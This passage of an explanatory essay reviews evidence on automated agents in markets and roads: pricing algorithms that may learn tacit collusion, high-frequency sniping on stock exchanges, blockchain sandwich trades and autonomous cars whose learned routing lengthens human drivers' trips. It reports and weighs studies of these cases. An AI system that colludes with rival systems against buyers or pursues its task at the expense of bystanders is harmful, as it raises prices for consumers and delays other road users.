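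This only weakly supports the idea that independent programs learn to collude. Coordination did not extend across suppliers, which suggests that a common program or shared data mattered more than trial and error between rivals. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the code and say they can't explain how the coordination arises. Under a settlement that the US Department of Justice proposed in November 2025, RealPage would have to stop using competitors' private data when the software runs and remove features that limit price cuts.

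Economists disagree about how sharing data affects prices. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, point out that sharing information can change prices even without collusion. Managerial Econ's *Algorithmic Pricing Paper by some middling economist* (2026) summarizes a model by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol in which firms that share occupancy data compete harder because they can respond to actual vacancies instead of the average. If that model describes apartment markets well, banning data sharing could raise some rents.

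### Online sellers and human override

Pricing software in online shops often lowers prices at first. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, a study of e-commerce data, found that sellers who began using automatic repricing tools cut their prices by about 17%, and that market prices fell by nearly 10%. The tools' suppliers then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price to try to get competitors to raise theirs. Market prices eventually rose by 11.4% where a seller adopted one of these strategies and faced fewer than six serious competitors.

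If both effects occurred in the same market, the price of a $100 product would fall to about $90 and then return to about $100. But the estimates come from different groups of products, and these price cycles were still rare in the data. The higher prices also weren't strictly emergent, because a supplier had deliberately written the resets into the software.

Software might even coordinate in buyers' favour. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, Zhao and Berman (2025) simulated sellers that learn both a price and a bid for advertising space. When customers look at only a few products, the sellers learn to bid less for advertisements, which lowers their costs and brings their prices below the competitive level. Data on about two million Amazon products fit this prediction, as the association between heavy use of algorithms and high prices was weaker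 where customers found it harder to search.

The interaction alone does not show that algorithms lowered prices. If heavy use of algorithms came with prices $2 higher where searching is easy and $1 higher where it is hard, the interaction would still have the predicted sign, even though buyers paid more in both cases. Zhao and Berman also had to infer the use of algorithms from how sellers' prices moved together.

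All of these field studies concern firms that left their software switched on. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm? (2025)* reports a laboratory experiment in which people could choose whether to use a pricing algorithm. They often overrode the algorithm or undercut its prices, which discouraged others from using it, and the experiment found only limited evidence that the option to delegate raised prices. It may understate the effect, because real firms might adopt the software more readily if they expected it to be profitable. Clark and Ershov also report suppliers' claims that most of their customers let the software run without intervention. If those claims are true, simulations without human managers may be closer to practice than the experiment is.

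### How a fast trader profits from an old price

Stock exchanges provide better evidence because their computers log every order. A market maker is a trader who continuously offers to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. Suppose one is offering to sell 1,000 shares at £10.02 each when news makes them worth £10.10. The market maker tries to cancel the offer while faster traders try to accept it. If a faster trader's message reaches the exchange first, that trader buys the shares and gains £80 at the market maker's expense.

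Traders call this sniping a stale quote. It can happen even when everyone is equally fast and has the same information, because most exchanges process messages one at a time. If nine traders try to buy at the old price while an equally fast market maker tries to cancel its quote, the market maker will lose nine times out of ten. It covers these losses by widening the gap between its buying and selling prices, so ordinary investors who took no part in the race pay for them.

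Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured these races on the London Stock Exchange. Public trading data record only the winner of each race, so the researchers obtained the exchange's complete message traffic for nine weeks in 2015, which also includes the losers' failed attempts to buy or cancel.

They found about 537 races per day for the average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest companies, or roughly one a minute. Together, the races made up 22% of trading volume. The winner most commonly beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. An average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth of the winners were losing money one second later.

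The researchers estimate that the races together cost investors about 0.53 basis points of the value they trade outside races, or £53 on £1 million. Eliminating the races would reduce the cost of trading by an estimated 17%. Extrapolating to stock markets worldwide, the researchers put the total at stake at around $5 billion a year, but this assumes that a relationship found over nine weeks in London also holds on exchanges with different rules.

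These results support both main explanations for exploitation. The exchange's rule makes winning a race profitable even when all traders are equal. In practice traders are unequal, and six firms won 82% of the races. Those six took about 80% of the offers taken in races but supplied only 42% of them, so on balance money flowed to them from the rest of the market.

### Trading in batches

A frequent batch auction collects orders for a short interval and then executes them together at a single price. The market maker has time to withdraw its old offer before the auction closes. Even if it fails to, the fast traders have to compete on price instead of speed. A bid of £10.02 loses to a bid of £10.05, and this pushes the price towards £10.10, so the market maker keeps most of the £80.

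The Taiwan Stock Exchange did the reverse on 23 March 2020, when it switched from auctions every five seconds to continuous trading. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compares Taiwan's 100 largest companies before and after the switch, with Korean shares as a control group. As the theory predicts, market makers lost more to better-timed traders, and trading became more expensive overall.

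A fall in the other component of trading costs, which covers market makers' profits and remaining expenses, partly offset the increase. In less frequently traded shares, the two changes cancelled out. Prices didn't become clearly more or less accurate. Total trading volume rose, and Indriawan and colleagues think this helps explain why exchanges, which earn fees on volume, seldom adopt batch auctions.

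The switch coincided with the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Indriawan and colleagues chose Korea because its response was similar, and they got the same results when they used periods further from March 2020. But Citadel Securities, a large market maker with an interest in the outcome, studied the same switch and reached the opposite conclusion. According to The Trade, it found lower bid-ask spreads, better liquidity and more stable prices under continuous trading. In *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022), Citadel Securities also objects that traders in a batch auction have to wait to learn whether their orders have gone through, which makes it harder to correct wrong prices.

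The length of the interval matters too. *Call auction frequency and market quality* (Twu and Wang, 2018) found that an earlier cut in Taiwan's auction interval, from 25 seconds to 5, improved the market overall. Five seconds is still at least 500,000 times as long as the usual winning margin in London, so a much shorter interval might remove most races with less waiting. A model by Ge and Yang (2025) predicts a different trade-off, in which batch auctions make trading easier but prices more volatile.

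The London data show the races, but the rule didn't change there, so the 17% saving is calculated rather than observed. Taiwan did change the rule, but researchers inferred the extra sniping from prices and volume without observing the races. Together, the two cases are good evidence that the rule matters, but weaker evidence of how much investors would save.

### Buying a place in the queue

A public blockchain is a shared ledger maintained by many computers. Users submit transactions, and whoever assembles the next block decides their order. Pending transactions are often visible to everyone, so an automated trader can detect a purchase before it goes through and pay to have its own trades placed before and after it.

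Many blockchain exchanges set prices by formula. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 tokens and $100,000, and the rule is that the two amounts multiplied together must stay the same. A user who pays in $10,000 receives 90.9 tokens (leaving out fees). Now an automated trader spots the order:

1. It first pays in $5,000 and receives 47.6 tokens, which raises the price.
2. The user's $10,000 then buys only 82.8 tokens.
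3. The trader sells its 47.6 tokens back for about $5,971.

The trader gains about $971 without taking much risk, and the user gets 9% fewer tokens. The harm has a clear baseline, which is the trade the user would have made if nobody had seen it coming. As in sniping, position in the queue decides who gains, but here the victim is the person placing an order rather than the one quoting a price.

The user can limit the damage by setting a minimum number of tokens to accept. In this example, an order that requires at least 90 tokens would fail, so the trader would have nothing to gain from the attack. But if the limit is tight, ordinary price movements will also make the order fail.

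Changing how transactions are ordered may reduce the user's loss or only change who profits from it. Sending orders privately to the party that assembles the block hides them from strangers, but that party could exploit the orders itself or sell the right to do so. An auction for the first place in the queue moves profit from the automated traders to whoever runs the auction, and the user still gets 82.8 tokens. Executing all the orders in a batch at one price goes further because it makes an order's place within the batch worthless, although traders can still compete over which batch an order enters.

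A fall in the number of visible attacks is poor evidence that users are better off. A more useful measure is the total they pay, including worse prices, fees and failed orders. The ledger records the exact sequence of completed trades, so researchers can recompute what a user would have received without the surrounding trades. It doesn't record private agreements about which trades go first, or trades that users gave up on.

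### Training cars on streets

Road networks have no equivalent of the exchange's message log. In a 2025 position paper on vehicles that learn their routes, Psarou and colleagues argued that simulated training can't be relied on for cities because developers lack accurate models of how people choose routes. Simulated drivers typically make the same trip at the same time every day, while real drivers change their plans, stay at home and respond differently to the same delay. A real network can also have as many as 10⁴⁰ feasible routes.

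The experiments used 22 drivers and two routes, where everyone does best on the shorter one. When a single autonomous car replaced a driver, every learning method tested found the right route quickly. When ten cars learned at once, five of seven standard methods still hadn't settled after 8,000 simulated days, or about 22 years. Some methods began to fail with as few as four learning cars.

The table shows average trip times in seconds for two methods that settled (MAPPO and IPPO) and two that didn't (ISAC and IQL). Before the cars arrived, the average was 53.1. In the last two columns, the human drivers could also change routes in response to the cars.

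| Method | Cars, fixed humans | Humans, fixed | Cars, adapting humans | Humans, adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 57.4 | 51.2 | 65.6 | 78.0 |
| IPPO | 59.1 | 55.9 | 65.3 | 74.1 |
| ISAC | 72.1 | 71.5 | 70.2 | 66.4 |
| IQL | 68.7 | 67.9 | 68.6 | 63.6 |

MAPPO was the best method for human drivers when they kept to their routes, but the worst once they could adapt. Their trips then took 52% longer because traffic drifted to the slower of the two stable patterns. Under ISAC and IQL, trips took slightly less time when drivers could adapt. A developer who tested these methods only on drivers with fixed routes would have wrongly chosen MAPPO.

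If simulation is inadequate, cars could instead learn in traffic, where each round of training takes a day and mistakes delay real people. Psarou and colleagues warn that this could disrupt a city for years. Training cars in simulation first and then adjusting them on the road would shorten the disruption, but developers would still start from a model of drivers that may be wrong.

If nobody has an accurate model of human drivers, the predicted disruption is also uncertain, because it comes from simulated drivers who switch routes with a probability of 10%. A company also doesn't have to train its cars from scratch. A car that follows current traffic reports doesn't need thousands of days of practice, although many such cars can still crowd the same street. The paper gives strong reasons not to trust a routing method just because it worked in simulation, but weaker reasons to expect that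 real fleets will cause the harm it describes.

### What a street trial would have to measure

A field trial of coordinated route guidance could partly settle whether the simulated results hold on real roads, if it also records the trips of drivers who don't receive the guidance. Guidance could shorten trips for the drivers who receive it and still harm everyone else, as happened with selfish fleets in the simulations.

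The effects may also be hard to detect. In the Ingolstadt simulation, selfish cars lengthened human drivers' trips by 1.66%. If a real city's average trip time varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 5%, and the days are independent, a trial would need about 140 days with the guidance and 140 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size. Over those nine months, roadworks, seasons and school holidays would also affect traffic. Alternating the two conditions week by week would reduce the effect of the seasons on the comparison, but drivers who changed their habits in a guided week might keep the new habits the following week.

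A shorter trial could give the guidance to a random half of volunteers in a single city and compare the two halves. That would show how the guidance affects its users but not how it affects the city as a whole, because the guided drivers would also change the traffic that the other half meets.

### Where simulated results carry over best

Simulated results are most likely to hold where the simulation can copy the rules exactly and the real system records what participants do. An exchange's matching rule and a blockchain pool's pricing formula are already computer code, so a model can run the same rule as the market. Participants also have money at stake, so they have a reason to find any advantage the rule allows. Even then, Taiwan's trading costs rose by less than the extra losses to sniping would suggest, because market makers' other costs and profits changed in a way the theory had not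 addressed.

For pricing software, the real-world evidence is partial. The prices and profits are real, and the German stations behaved in several of the ways the simulated sellers did. But outsiders can see only the prices, not the programs, so they can't tell whether two programs learned to avoid competing or one supplier designed them that way. The right remedy depends on the cause, because a ban on sharing private data wouldn't affect independent programs that learn from public prices.

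The results are least likely to hold where the modeller has to assume how people will react, or where nobody stands to lose anything. Project Deal used real goods, but no participant had to accept the trades that a weaker agent made, so it couldn't show whether people who lost money would complain, change agents or stop trading. In the road simulations, the modeller programs how drivers react, and with 22 drivers and two routes, changing those programmed reactions was enough to reverse which learning method worked best for them.
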